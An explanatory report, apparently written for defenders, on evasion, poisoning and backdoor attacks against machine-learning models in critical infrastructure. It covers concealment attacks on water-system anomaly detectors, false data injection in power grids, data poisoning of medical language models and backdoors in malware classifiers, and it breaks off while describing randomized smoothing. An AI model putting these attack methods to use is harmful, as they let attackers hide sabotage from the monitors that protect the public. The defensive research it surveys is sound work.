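# Defending AI in critical infrastructure against evasion, poisoning and backdoors

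## What does AI do in critical infrastructure, and how can it be attacked?

Critical infrastructure is the machinery, facilities and information systems that government, public health and the economy cannot do without, such as power grids, waterworks, railways and hospitals. The companies and agencies that run these systems increasingly use machine-learning models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by an engineer. A model may forecast tomorrow's electricity demand, watch a network for intruders, estimate when a pump will fail or judge whether a sensor reading looks right. Because these models depend on data, they can be attacked in ways that ordinary software cannot. An attacker can feed the finished model a misleading input, corrupt the data it learns from, or hide a behaviour in it that appears only when a chosen signal arrives. The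 field of adversarial machine learning studies such attacks and the defences against them.

### Where the models sit

Since 2001, American law has counted a physical or virtual system as critical infrastructure if its loss would cripple national security, the economy, or public health or safety, a definition that Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes as based on consequences. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal coordinator, works with 16 sectors. CISA's *critical infrastructure sectors* page lists energy, water, transport, health care, the defence industrial base and, less obviously, commercial facilities. Private firms own much of this infrastructure, so many separate owners make the decisions about AI. CISA estimates that its proposed incident-reporting rules would cover more than 300,000 entities, according to Mondaq's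 *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules*.

All these sectors use operational technology (OT). The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. A controller that opens a valve is one example.

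Engineers often describe an industrial site with the Purdue Model, a ladder of levels that runs from the physical process up to the corporate office. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance with agencies from six other countries, gives examples of AI at each level:

- Level 0 holds the field devices, meaning sensors and actuators. Their readings supply the data for training predictive models.
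- Level 1 holds local controllers, such as the programmable logic controllers that regulate a single process or line. Some modern ones run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies on the spot.
- Level 2 is local supervision, where operators watch a process on their screens. Models here look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator.
- Level 3 supervises the whole site and includes the historian, a database of past readings. Models use that history to predict when equipment will need maintenance.
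- Levels 4 and 5, which CISA treats together, are the enterprise and business networks. Language models and AI agents may improve business workflows there, and other models analyse office and plant data together for signs of a threat.

Predictive models, which turn measurements into a forecast or a verdict, thus sit mostly at levels 0 to 3. Language models sit mostly at levels 4 and 5, often working on data that the site has exported from its OT network. The division is a matter of typical practice and could shift. The US National Security Agency says that organisations are putting more AI into OT and thereby adding points of attack, according to Executive Gov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. (The same article explains an oddity of vocabulary: since an executive order of 29 September 2026, US agencies write "super intelligence" in official communications where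 they used to write "artificial intelligence".)

Data also travel up the ladder. A reading starts at level 0, passes through a controller, appears on an operator's screen and is stored in the historian. Engineers may later use the stored readings to train a new model, so one false reading can mislead the current model and also affect its replacement.

### A water treatment plant

Consider a water treatment plant whose sensors record tank levels, flow rates and pump states once a minute. The plant's engineers train an anomaly detector on a year of this history. An anomaly detector is a model that learns normal behaviour and raises an alarm when readings depart from it. This one learns, for example, that the tank level rises some minutes after the inlet valve opens. From the recent past it computes the readings it expects, x̂, and compares them with the readings that arrive, x:

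f(x) = alarm if ‖x − x̂‖ > τ, and no alarm otherwise

Here ‖x − x̂‖ is the size of the gap between x and x̂, and τ is a threshold the engineers choose. Normal readings can change as pumps wear and filters clog, so the engineers retrain the detector every few months on newer data.

The plant is invented, but this type of system is ordinary. One aim of CISA's strategy to 2030 is better anomaly detection for OT, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical infrastructure* (2026).

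### Three attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), provides the standard vocabulary for attacks on such models. Let f be the finished model, x an input and y the correct output.

**Evasion** means changing the input to a finished model so that it gives a wrong output:

f(x) = y, but f(x + δ) ≠ y, where δ is small

Suppose an attacker is overfilling a tank at the water plant. The true readings x would set off the alarm, but the attacker controls the level sensor's signal and adds a correction δ that brings the gap back under τ, so the alarm doesn't go off.

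The meaning of "small" depends on the setting. In image research it usually means a change that a person would not notice, which researchers measure by the largest change to any pixel, the number of pixels changed, or the overall length of δ. A plant has no such natural standard. Its readings have to agree with one another, which narrows the attacker's choices. For example, a tank cannot fill while its inlet is shut and its pumps are off. Vassilev and colleagues report a similar difficulty in network security, where attacks designed for images produce inputs that could not occur in real traffic. However, people don't inspect forty columns of numbers the way they look at a photograph, so a δ that would be obvious in an image might go unnoticed in a sensor log.

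**Poisoning** means changing the data a model learns from so that the trained model misbehaves. If T(D) is the model that results from training on data D, and P is a set of records that the attacker adds, then:

T(D) behaves properly, but T(D ∪ P) does not

The attacker may also alter records already in D, the training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case much like the water plant. Operators retrain attack detectors for industrial control systems on data from live operation to keep up with drift in the plant. While these data are being collected, an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors. The retrained detector then accepts those signals as normal and misses the real attack later.

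Many papers distinguish between attackers who control the labels in the training data (the correct answers attached to each example) and attackers who don't. This distinction matters little for the water-plant detector, because it uses no labels and treats everything in the historian as normal. An attacker who gets a reading into the historian has in effect labelled it normal.

Some poisoning degrades the model on all inputs, which tends to show up in routine accuracy tests. Targeted poisoning changes the model's behaviour on only a few chosen inputs, so it is much harder to catch.

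A **backdoor** is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger, a particular input pattern t, is present:

f(x) = y, but f(x + t) = z, where z is the attacker's choice

In the first published example, from 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels on those images to a class they had chosen. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. At the water plant, the trigger might be three short dips in a flow reading, after which the detector reports no anomaly regardless of what is happening in the tanks. Without the trigger, the detector performs as well as one without a backdoor, so it would pass an acceptance test that measures only clean accuracy (accuracy on inputs that nobody has tampered with).

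The three classes of attack overlap in backdoors. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, as Gu and colleagues did, or by tampering with the model itself without touching the operator's data. For instance, the attacker could retrain a copy with the trigger in place and pass it on, or alter the training code. Vassilev and colleagues call direct tampering "model poisoning", but the definition of poisoning above is narrower and covers only data. A plant that buys its detector from a supplier cannot rule out a backdoor even with a perfect record of its own data, because the backdoor could have arrived in the weights, the numbers that training sets inside the model. Once the backdoor is in place, the attacker still has to get the trigger into a live input, which takes much the same access as evasion.

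### The threat model

Whether a defence works depends on the attacker it has to stop. A threat model is a description of what that attacker wants, knows and can change, and at which stage of the AI model's life cycle. Threat models matter more in machine learning than in cryptography, where some methods have formal security proofs. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and that the evidence for most defences is that they have worked in tests so far.

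An attacker may want to violate the model's integrity, so that it gives the output the attacker wants, or its availability, so that nobody can use it. An attack that keeps a detector silent during an overflow violates integrity. Causing so many false alarms that the operators switch the detector off would violate availability, and an attacker might well prefer to do that. The taxonomy adds another goal, the theft of private information. Theft is separate from evasion, poisoning and backdoors, but it can make them easier, since an attacker who has reconstructed the model can use the copy to plan an evasion.

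A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. A grey-box attacker knows something in between, perhaps the type of model but not its weights. Attackers with limited knowledge can still succeed. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques can work with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model and test the attack on it, because inputs that fool one model often fool another. The most demanding test of a defence is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

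In the taxonomy, an attacker may control the training data, the model, the source code or the inputs during operation, or may be able to query the model. The taxonomy also records whether the attacker can set the labels. The table matches these types of access to the stage at which each attack enters.

| Attack | Stage | What the attacker must control | Example at the water plant |
|---|---|---|---|
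| Evasion | Service | Live inputs | False level readings conceal an overflow |
| Poisoning | Data collection, training, retraining | Part of the training data | Months of slightly false readings stretch what counts as normal |
| Backdoor through data | Data collection, training or retraining, then service | Part of the training data, later a live input | Records with a rare flow pattern teach the detector to stay silent |
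| Backdoor through weights or code | Development, supply or update, then service | The model file or training code, later a live input | A supplier's update arrives with the trigger already inside |

A usable threat model is specific. One for the plant might describe an outsider who wants to overflow a tank unnoticed, knows the type of detector, and can alter two of forty sensor signals after deployment. If the attacker is instead a maintenance contractor who can write to the historian, checks on live inputs lose much of their value, because the contractor may have poisoned the detector's training data months before the tank overflows.

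### What operational technology changes

Much of the research on these attacks concerns images, text and malware. Several features of OT make its results hard to carry over.

Errors in critical infrastructure have physical consequences. The main concern in ordinary information technology is usually the data, but in operational technology (OT), according to NIST, human safety comes first, protection of the process comes second, and even a momentary outage may be unacceptable. A defence's worst case therefore matters more than its average performance. A detector that catches 99 of 100 attacks is inadequate if the one it misses poisons a town's water. Switching off a suspect model is also safe only if something else can take over.

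NIST puts the lifetime of operational technology (OT) components at 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for information technology, and a whole system can last more than 20. Many OT devices lack the memory or computing power for added security functions, and operators often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. A controller from 2010 may therefore be unable to support a defence that needs a new processor or monthly retraining. The long service life also gives attackers years to study a system that barely changes.

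NIST also describes long delays, and delays that vary widely, as unacceptable in OT. CISA warns that AI systems may fail to meet such timing requirements, especially when they take an active part in control. Some defences run a model many times on each input and compare the answers. The extra seconds don't matter for a maintenance forecast due by Friday, but they may be too slow for a control loop.

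Finally, attacks are so rare compared with normal operation that most alarms from even a good detector can be false. Suppose the detector at the water plant gives a verdict every minute, or 525,600 a year, and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1 per cent of normal minutes, which produces about 525 false alarms. If there is one attack that year, lasting an hour, and the detector catches every minute of it, only 60 of about 585 alarms are real, or roughly one in ten. If a defence then makes the detector more sensitive to manipulation but doubles its false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms falls to about 5 per cent. These figures are invented, but the effect is general, and CISA tells operators to weigh false positives against the base rate of true ones for this reason. Operators who tire of false alarms start to ignore alarms, and an attacker can exploit that without touching the model.

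A "cross-domain" defence is a single strategy that covers evasion, poisoning and backdoors throughout a model's life and in more than one sector. It has to combine several measures, because filtering live sensor readings does not remove poisoned historical data, and controlling that data does not protect against tampered weights from a supplier. These measures have to extend from the first sensor log through purchase, testing and service to each retraining, which reintroduces risks that the original checks had ruled out. Water plants, railways and hospitals can share methods for tracing data or testing a model, but a tank fills over minutes, a train may need a braking decision in a fraction of a second, and a hospital cannot suspend care while engineers investigate. Each operator therefore has to define its own threat model, its tolerance for delay and false alarms, and its fallback, which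 is the non-AI control or manual procedure that takes over when the model fails or operators stop trusting it.

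## Have such attacks worked on infrastructure systems?

In experiments, researchers have hidden sabotage from the detectors that guard water systems and passed false measurements through the checks that power grids rely on. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of evasion, poisoning or a backdoor against an AI model that runs or guards working infrastructure. The attackers' abilities also vary widely between experiments, from falsifying one sensor to knowing everything about the detector, so a result means little unless those abilities are stated.

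The studies of detectors often report recall, the share of attack readings that a detector flags, and precision, the share of its alarms that are real.

### Hiding sabotage in a water system

The fullest evidence on evasion comes from water distribution. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) attacked a detector that, much like the one at the invented treatment plant, raises an alarm when the gap between actual and expected readings passes a threshold. The expected readings come from an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. Because it was trained only on normal operation, it reproduces normal readings well and abnormal ones badly. The gap is the average squared error over all signals, and the threshold is set just above the error on 99.5 per cent of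 the training data. To reduce false alarms, the detector averages this error over a short window before comparing it with the threshold.

Erba and colleagues used two systems. One was a simulated water network with 43 variables, recorded every 15 minutes. The other was a physical testbed in Singapore, a small working distribution system, from which they used data from 82 sensors, recorded every second. Before anyone tried to fool it, the detector had a recall of 0.60 on the first system and 0.68 on the second, meaning it missed 40% and 32% of the attack readings.

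The attacker in this study sits on the network between the local controllers and the supervisory system, where the detector gets its data. During the sabotage, the attacker rewrites the readings the detector receives. The simplest method replays readings from an earlier, normal day. The white-box attacker searches for values the detector will accept. The black-box attacker cannot query the detector. This attacker records normal traffic, trains a separate neural network on it and uses that network to turn abnormal readings into plausible ones.

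| What the attacker can reach | Method | Recall, simulated network | Recall, physical testbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no concealment) | None | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All sensors | Replay | 0 | 0.07 |
| All sensors | White-box | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All sensors | Black-box | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Reads all sensors, rewrites those of one controller | Replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Reads all sensors, rewrites those of one controller | White-box | 0.34 | 0.12 |
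| Reads all sensors, rewrites those of one controller | Black-box | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Reads and rewrites only the sensors of one controller | Black-box | 0.39 | 0.45 |

An attacker who controls every sensor can hide an attack without machine learning by replaying earlier readings. Replay becomes unreliable when some sensors are out of reach, because the old readings contradict the true ones. On the simulated network, replay often raised the detector's recall above its original 0.60, meaning that it caught more of the attacks, and replay became dependable only when the attacker controlled about 40 of the 43 variables. The physical relationships between a plant's readings therefore protect it against this crude attack.

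It protects less well against an attacker who has learned what consistent readings look like. On the physical testbed, white-box manipulation of four of the 82 sensors cut recall from 0.68 to 0.12. The black-box attacker needed only about 16 hours of eavesdropping on normal data, along with control of all the sensors, to cut recall there to 0.24. The same black-box method also worked against two detectors built on other kinds of neural network, so keeping a detector's design secret may not keep an operator safe.

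Erba and colleagues then installed the detector on the live testbed and manipulated the plant's actuators in five ways, for between one and 22 minutes each. The detector caught four of the five unconcealed manipulations, but none when the researchers concealed them. The black-box calculation took about five milliseconds, and readings were ten seconds apart. This is good evidence that the attack can run in real time. It is weaker evidence of how hard the attack would be to mount, because the researchers controlled all the recorded sensors and simulated rewriting the values without having to break in.

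### Teaching a detector to accept an attack

An attacker who controls one sensor but has no access to the plant's network is in a weaker position, because the controller and the detector receive the same false reading. This makes it difficult to hide a damaging attack while it happens. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) asked whether such an attacker could first corrupt the data that operators use to retrain the detector, so that a later attack would go unnoticed.

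The attacker has to satisfy several demands at once. Let A be the planned attack, D the existing training data, P the poisoned readings and V a set of untouched normal readings. Write L for the detector's total reconstruction error on a set of readings, and g for the error that it compares with its alarm threshold τ. The attacker wants the P that minimises

L(A, w), where w are the weights that result from training on D ∪ P,

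subject to g(P) ≤ τ and g(V) ≤ τ.

The first constraint exists because the operator, as a precaution, retrains only on data that raised no alarm. The poisoned data must therefore look normal when it arrives, so the attacker has to work in small steps. The second constraint prevents the retrained detector from raising alarms on normal readings, since a sudden run of false alarms would lead someone to investigate.

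Kravchik and colleagues tested two ways of finding such poison on data from another Singapore testbed, a scaled-down treatment plant with a six-stage purification process. They took seven attacks from its records. In each, a false tank-level reading makes the controller overfill a tank or drain it until a pump runs dry. Without poisoning, the detector would flag readings this far from normal. They varied how many consecutive readings the detector examines together, from two to 30, which gave 28 combinations of attack and detector. The simpler method got the attack past the retrained detector in 25 of the 28, and the more elaborate one did so in 20. When the simpler method succeeded, it needed between one and 39 poisoned sequences.

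An attack that lowered the reported level by a millimetre a second failed with both methods whenever the detector examined ten or more readings together and used a stricter threshold than the default. With the default threshold, the same attack needed only one or two poisoned sequences to succeed. The operator's ordinary settings therefore had a large effect on the outcome, even though nobody chose them with poisoning in mind.

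These results come from conditions that favoured the attacker, who knew everything about the detector, including when the operators would retrain it. Each detector modelled only three or four signals, far fewer than a full plant would have. On artificial test signals, the poisoning often had to run for longer than the entire original training set, which would give the plant's natural drift time to undo it and staff time to notice. An earlier study, *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), concluded that detectors of this sort resist poisoning better than image or malware classifiers do. Both findings can hold, because poisoning can be possible but slow and easily disrupted.

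*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) tested whether poison designed for a detector built on one type of neural network would work on a detector built on another. It failed in all 70 combinations of settings. The poison reduced the second detector's error on the planned attack about as much as it had for the one the poison was designed for, but not enough to prevent the alarm.

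They also moved from recorded data to the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control engineers have long used as a benchmark. Its controllers respond to a false reading by opening or closing valves, which changes other signals that the detector also sees, so the attacker has to predict the response of the whole plant. The same manipulation shut the plant down at one moment and did nothing at another. After four rounds of poisoning, shutdowns became more frequent and began with smaller manipulations, so an attacker might shut the plant down by accident before the real attack began. The researchers had to train two extra models, one to predict the plant's behaviour and another to predict shutdowns. A well-funded group might manage that for one important target, but compromising a sensor would not be enough on its own to carry out the attack.

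### Slowing the messages in a mixing plant

The two water studies concern false readings, but an attacker can also leave every value intact and interfere with its timing. Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026), in *Baiting AI*, built a plant that mixes liquids from two reservoirs in a main tank, using commercial industrial controllers. Their attacker sits on the link between a controller and its valves and level meters, and briefly delays selected messages. A valve that closes slightly late lets in slightly too much liquid. Over many batches, the product drifts from its recipe and the valves wear out sooner.

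Two software agents learned the attack by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and keeps those that earn a reward. One agent learned when to interfere, and the other learned which messages to delay. They earned more reward for causing a larger disturbance with less chance of detection. The agents trained in a simulation, and the researchers then tested the attack on the physical plant.

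Five neural-network detectors caught delays at random moments with recalls between 0.84 and 0.99. Against the cautious version of the learned attack, the recall of all five fell to about 0.70 when the agents had no information about how the detectors worked. With partial information, the agents reduced it to between 0.28 and 0.37, and with full information to 0.001 or less.

The figure of 0.70 makes the detectors look better than they were, because their precision also fell to about 0.51, from between 0.82 and nearly 1 against random delays. Roughly half of the alarms were therefore false. An operator would still receive plenty of alarms but would have little reason to trust any one of them. Pasikhani and colleagues' summary figures for the fall in recall vary a little between parts of the paper, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact values.

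The cautious attack put the plant about 3 per cent off its set points, the target values for the process, while a more aggressive version reached 9 per cent but was easier to detect in most settings. A 3 per cent deviation might be tolerable in a cleaning fluid but dangerous in a drug. Pasikhani and colleagues expect the attack to transfer best to batch processes such as blending and dosing, where small delays are hard to distinguish from normal variation. In fast motion control or a safety loop, a delay of milliseconds could be noticeable. They tested only neural-network detectors, not ones that check readings against fixed physical rules.

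### False measurements in the power grid

The best-known result on power grids predates the current wave of AI and concerns a statistical check that doesn't use machine learning. It shows exactly why a set of false readings can pass a consistency test.

Grid operators cannot measure everything, so they use state estimation, a calculation that infers the condition of the grid from a large set of imperfect meters. In its linear form:

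z = Hx + e

Here z is the vector of meter readings, x the unknown state of the grid (in practice, the voltage angles at its nodes), and e the measurement errors. The grid's layout and the properties of its lines determine the matrix H, which describes how each reading depends on the state. The operator computes the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, usually by weighted least squares, which gives more weight to more accurate meters.

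As *Data Injection Attacks on Smart Grids with Multiple Adversaries* (2016) explains, this method has no robustness of its own against outliers, so one bad meter can distort the whole estimate. Operators therefore look at the residual r = z − Hx̂, the part of the readings that the estimate fails to explain. They accept the readings as clean if

‖z − Hx̂‖ ≤ τ

and otherwise search for the faulty meter.

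Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, identified a class of errors that this test cannot see. Suppose the attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, where c is any change in the state that the attacker would like the operator to believe in. The best fit to the new readings is x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

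This equals the original residual, so if the true readings would have passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large c is. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because it would reject the true readings just as often.

Suppose a substation feeds two lines, with a meter on each line and a third on the total. If an attacker adds 10 megawatts to the reading for the first line, the lines no longer add up to the total and the test detects the error. If the attacker adds 10 megawatts to both the first line and the total, the readings still add up, and the operator sees a load that does not exist. To do this, the attacker must know how the three meters relate and be able to change the readings of two.

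In general, the attacker must know H and have access to every meter for which Hc is not zero. *Smart False Data Injection attacks against State Estimation in Power Grid* (2018) shows that, on a simulated grid with five nodes, the usual check detects random bad data but misses an injection crafted with knowledge of H. An attacker might seek profit rather than a blackout. Electricity prices at each node depend on the estimated state, so a trader who could shift the estimate might make money from it.

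False data that passes the residual test also reaches any AI model that takes the estimated state as input or trains on past estimates. A learned detector that checks only whether the readings agree with one another will miss the same attacks as the residual test. A detector that also uses the grid's history could do better, since readings can agree with one another and still be improbable for a Sunday night. But an attacker can then target the detector itself, as in the water experiments.

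Learned models have also given attackers a route that avoids the meters. Utilities forecast demand partly from weather data, which many get from outside services. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, showed in simulation that an attacker who knew nothing about the forecasting model or the grid could push a load forecast up or down by falsifying temperatures from such a service. A forecast that is too low may leave the utility short of generation, while one that is too high wastes money on running unneeded plants.

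Other researchers have used reinforcement learning to attack the controllers that keep a grid's frequency stable. Pasikhani and colleagues review several of these studies and note that they were run in simulation. The mathematical case for attacks on power systems is strong, but the evidence from physical equipment is much weaker than it is for water systems.

### Road signs, medical text and malware

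The most famous demonstration in the field comes from transport. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put stickers on a stop sign that led an image classifier to read it as a speed-limit sign. The attackers could touch the sign but not the car's computer. However, they knew how the classifier worked, and it came from a research project rather than a vehicle on sale.

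*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang et al., 2025) tested attacks of this kind on the sign recognition in commercial cars. A few worked reliably on particular functions of particular cars, but most transferred poorly, and the overall success rate was far below what the academic results had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems store a sign once they have recognised it, so a sticker that disrupts recognition for part of the car's approach may have no effect. Success against a model is therefore weak evidence that an attack will work on a product that uses the model. The 2018 result still holds for classifiers, but it is a poor guide to the risk on the road in 2026.

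In the most relevant health care experiment, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced a very small fraction of a language model's training text with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to give harmful answers to medical questions, yet they scored as well as clean models on the standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital that chose its model by those benchmarks would have had no warning. The attacker would not need access to a hospital or to the developer, because developers collect much of their training text from the open web. However, the experiment did not test whether the harmful answers would affect clinical care or injure patients.

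Infrastructure operators such as power companies and hospitals use learned classifiers to detect malicious files. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors in several such classifiers, for Windows programs, PDF documents and Android apps. Their attacker could contribute files to the training data but could not choose the labels. The poisoned files were harmless but carried a trigger, and after training, the classifier tended to pass malware that carried the same trigger. Checking the labels would not have exposed the attack, because the poisoned files were correctly labelled as harmless.

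### Has it happened outside the laboratory?

There appears to be no public confirmation of an evasion, poisoning or backdoor attack on the AI in a working power grid, water system, railway or hospital. The sources that might be expected to report one mostly contain warnings and experiments.

Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, collected 93 distinct threats to machine-learning systems of all kinds. They took 55 from the academic literature, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 26 from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI maintained by the research organisation MITRE. The total does not measure how many systems have been attacked, and many of the threats concern chatbots and cloud services that have little in common with infrastructure such as pumping stations.

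The trade outlet ExecutiveGov, in an article promoting a military research conference, warns that adversaries could corrupt the data behind defence AI, but it also names no military system that an attacker has actually poisoned. Its examples are laboratory results, such as an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, and a hypothetical case of altered pictures of enemy vehicles.

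It does describe one real-world campaign. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, has tried to get AI models to repeat Russian propaganda, and later research found that popular chatbots cite websites associated with it. Of these examples, this is the closest to real-world poisoning, but the targets are public chatbots, not infrastructure systems. The citations are also ambiguous evidence of poisoning, since a chatbot may find a page through a live search without having trained on it.

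The closest precedent for concealment inside a plant is Stuxnet, the malware that attacked nuclear centrifuges in Iran. Erba and colleagues recount that it changed the speed of the centrifuges while falsifying the sensor readings that would have revealed the change. Stuxnet deceived conventional monitoring, not a learned model, but it shows that at least one attacker has hidden physical sabotage behind false data, the tactic assumed in the water experiments.

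Operators can take some comfort from the lack of known cases, because a widespread practice would probably have left traces by now. But these attacks are unusually easy to miss. The water detectors missed 32 to 40 per cent of attack readings even when nobody was trying to fool them, so another missed alarm would look like an ordinary error. Poisoning is even harder to recognise. Kravchik and colleagues describe a successful attacker as one who keeps the detector's behaviour on normal data intact. The evidence lies in training records that may be months old when the damage occurs. Investigators of an overflow would look for a stuck valve or a stolen password well before they examined old sensor data.

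### Would a real attacker bother?

Apruzzese and colleagues (2022) doubt that most attackers would use such methods. Their paper's title, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, refers to the calculations researchers use to find the most effective change to an input. They argue that actual attackers get around AI systems with simple tactics, and that companies have therefore given sophisticated attacks a low priority. On this view, an intruder with access to a plant will steal a password or send a false command, and does not need to study the anomaly detector.

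The experiments lend this view some support. Erba and colleagues' most effective attacker on the simulated network simply replayed old data. Pasikhani and colleagues' attacker already sits between the controller and the valves and could do damage from there immediately. Both attackers must break into the plant before they can attack the AI, so measures that keep intruders out would stop these attacks along with many others. Someone who wants to cause one quick outage has little reason to attack the AI as well.

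The argument is weaker for an attacker who wants to remain undetected. Fooling the detector gives such an attacker time to wear out equipment over months or to keep access to a plant for use in a later conflict. Kravchik and colleagues note that state-sponsored groups commonly attack industrial systems, and such groups have the resources to study a single target closely.

That study may also be getting easier. In *Baiting AI*, software agents found the timing of the delays by trial and error, which would otherwise have required a patient expert. The version with two cooperating agents settled on its strategy after about 450 practice runs. The attacker still needed a faithful simulation of the plant and access to the real one, and automation helps more with the simulation than with the access.

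The comparison with ordinary intrusion also assumes that the attacker has to get into the plant, as in the water and mixing experiments. But an attacker can instead supply a false temperature through a weather service, post misinformation on a public website or add a harmless-looking file to a malware collection. The operator or its supplier later brings this data inside voluntarily, and a firewall around the plant does not check whether it is true.

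## How well can a model resist manipulated inputs?

An operator who cannot keep every false reading out of a plant can try to build a model that gives the right answer anyway. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this, and other researchers have broken a large number of them. Vassilev and colleagues name three approaches that have held up so far: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification. All three reduce accuracy and require more computing time, and nearly all the evidence for them comes from image classifiers.

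### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, engineers attack a model while it is still learning and train it on the results. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as two nested problems:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, and L is the loss, which grows as the output moves away from the correct answer y. S is the set of changes δ the attacker may make, and E is the average over the data. The inner problem is the attacker's search for the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the outer problem is training, which looks for weights that keep the loss small even under that change.

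In practice, the training program first makes a small random change to each example. It then calculates which direction of change would raise the loss fastest, moves a short step that way, and pulls the result back into S if it has left. After about ten steps, it adjusts the weights so that the model gives the correct answer on the altered example. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a ten-step round takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

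If the inner search always found the worst change, a low loss would guarantee that no allowed attack could succeed on those examples. But the search may miss the worst change. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and got very similar losses, with no outliers. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the search comes close to the worst case.

The public leaderboard RobustBench tests defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers a model's score if someone finds a better attack. Its best-known tasks use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each by up to 8. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

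| Model | Task | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no defence | CIFAR-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (ranked first) | CIFAR-10 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Top-ranked model | CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 42.66% |

Defended models resist manipulated inputs far better than undefended ones, but the best CIFAR-10 model still fails on more than a quarter of the images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it on 300 million synthetic images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists it as still first in the rankings in June 2026.

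More computing power is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent, and that reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations. They also estimate, from a small study, that people score only about 90 per cent on the attacked images. The attack has changed roughly a tenth of these images so much that the original label no longer fits. Some attacks succeed because they destroy the information needed to answer correctly, and an attacker can do the same to a plant's inputs.

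### What robustness costs on ordinary inputs

The leaderboard understates how much clean accuracy is lost by defending a model. Its best defended model is only about one percentage point less accurate than the undefended one, but it is also much larger and was trained on the extra images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary model has an error rate of 0.5 per cent, against 6.3 per cent for the top defended model.

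In a fairer comparison, with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, Bunzel found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The ImageNet figure is the most reliable because Bunzel could match every model there to an ordinary one of exactly the same design, whereas he had to use a related design for many of the CIFAR models. The averages include older models, which lose more than the newer ones.

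One explanation for the loss is that ordinary models rely partly on faint patterns that help on normal data but that an attacker can easily reverse. Adversarial training makes a model ignore these patterns. A maintenance model may need them, because the first sign of a worn bearing could be a change in vibration smaller than those engineers have trained it to ignore. Mądry and colleagues also found that robust models need much larger networks, which is a problem for a controller with little memory.

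The method is harder to apply to anomaly detectors because the formula needs a correct answer y for every example, while the water-plant detector learns from unlabelled readings that it treats as normal. Applied directly, the inner search would look for small changes that make normal readings seem abnormal, and training would teach the detector to accept them. That might reduce false alarms, but it would make it easier for an attacker to pass off abnormal readings as normal. To train against this kind of concealment, engineers need examples of abnormal readings from simulations or staged faults, so the detector will be best prepared for the kinds of sabotage they thought of.

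### Adding noise and taking a vote

A model that withstands every known attack may still fail against one nobody has tried. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit changes the output. Randomized smoothing is the certified method that works on the largest models. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved its exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

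The method adds steps before and after an existing model. A program makes many copies of the input and adds random noise, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, to every value in each copy. The model classifies each copy, and the program outputs the class with the most votes or abstains if the vote is too close.

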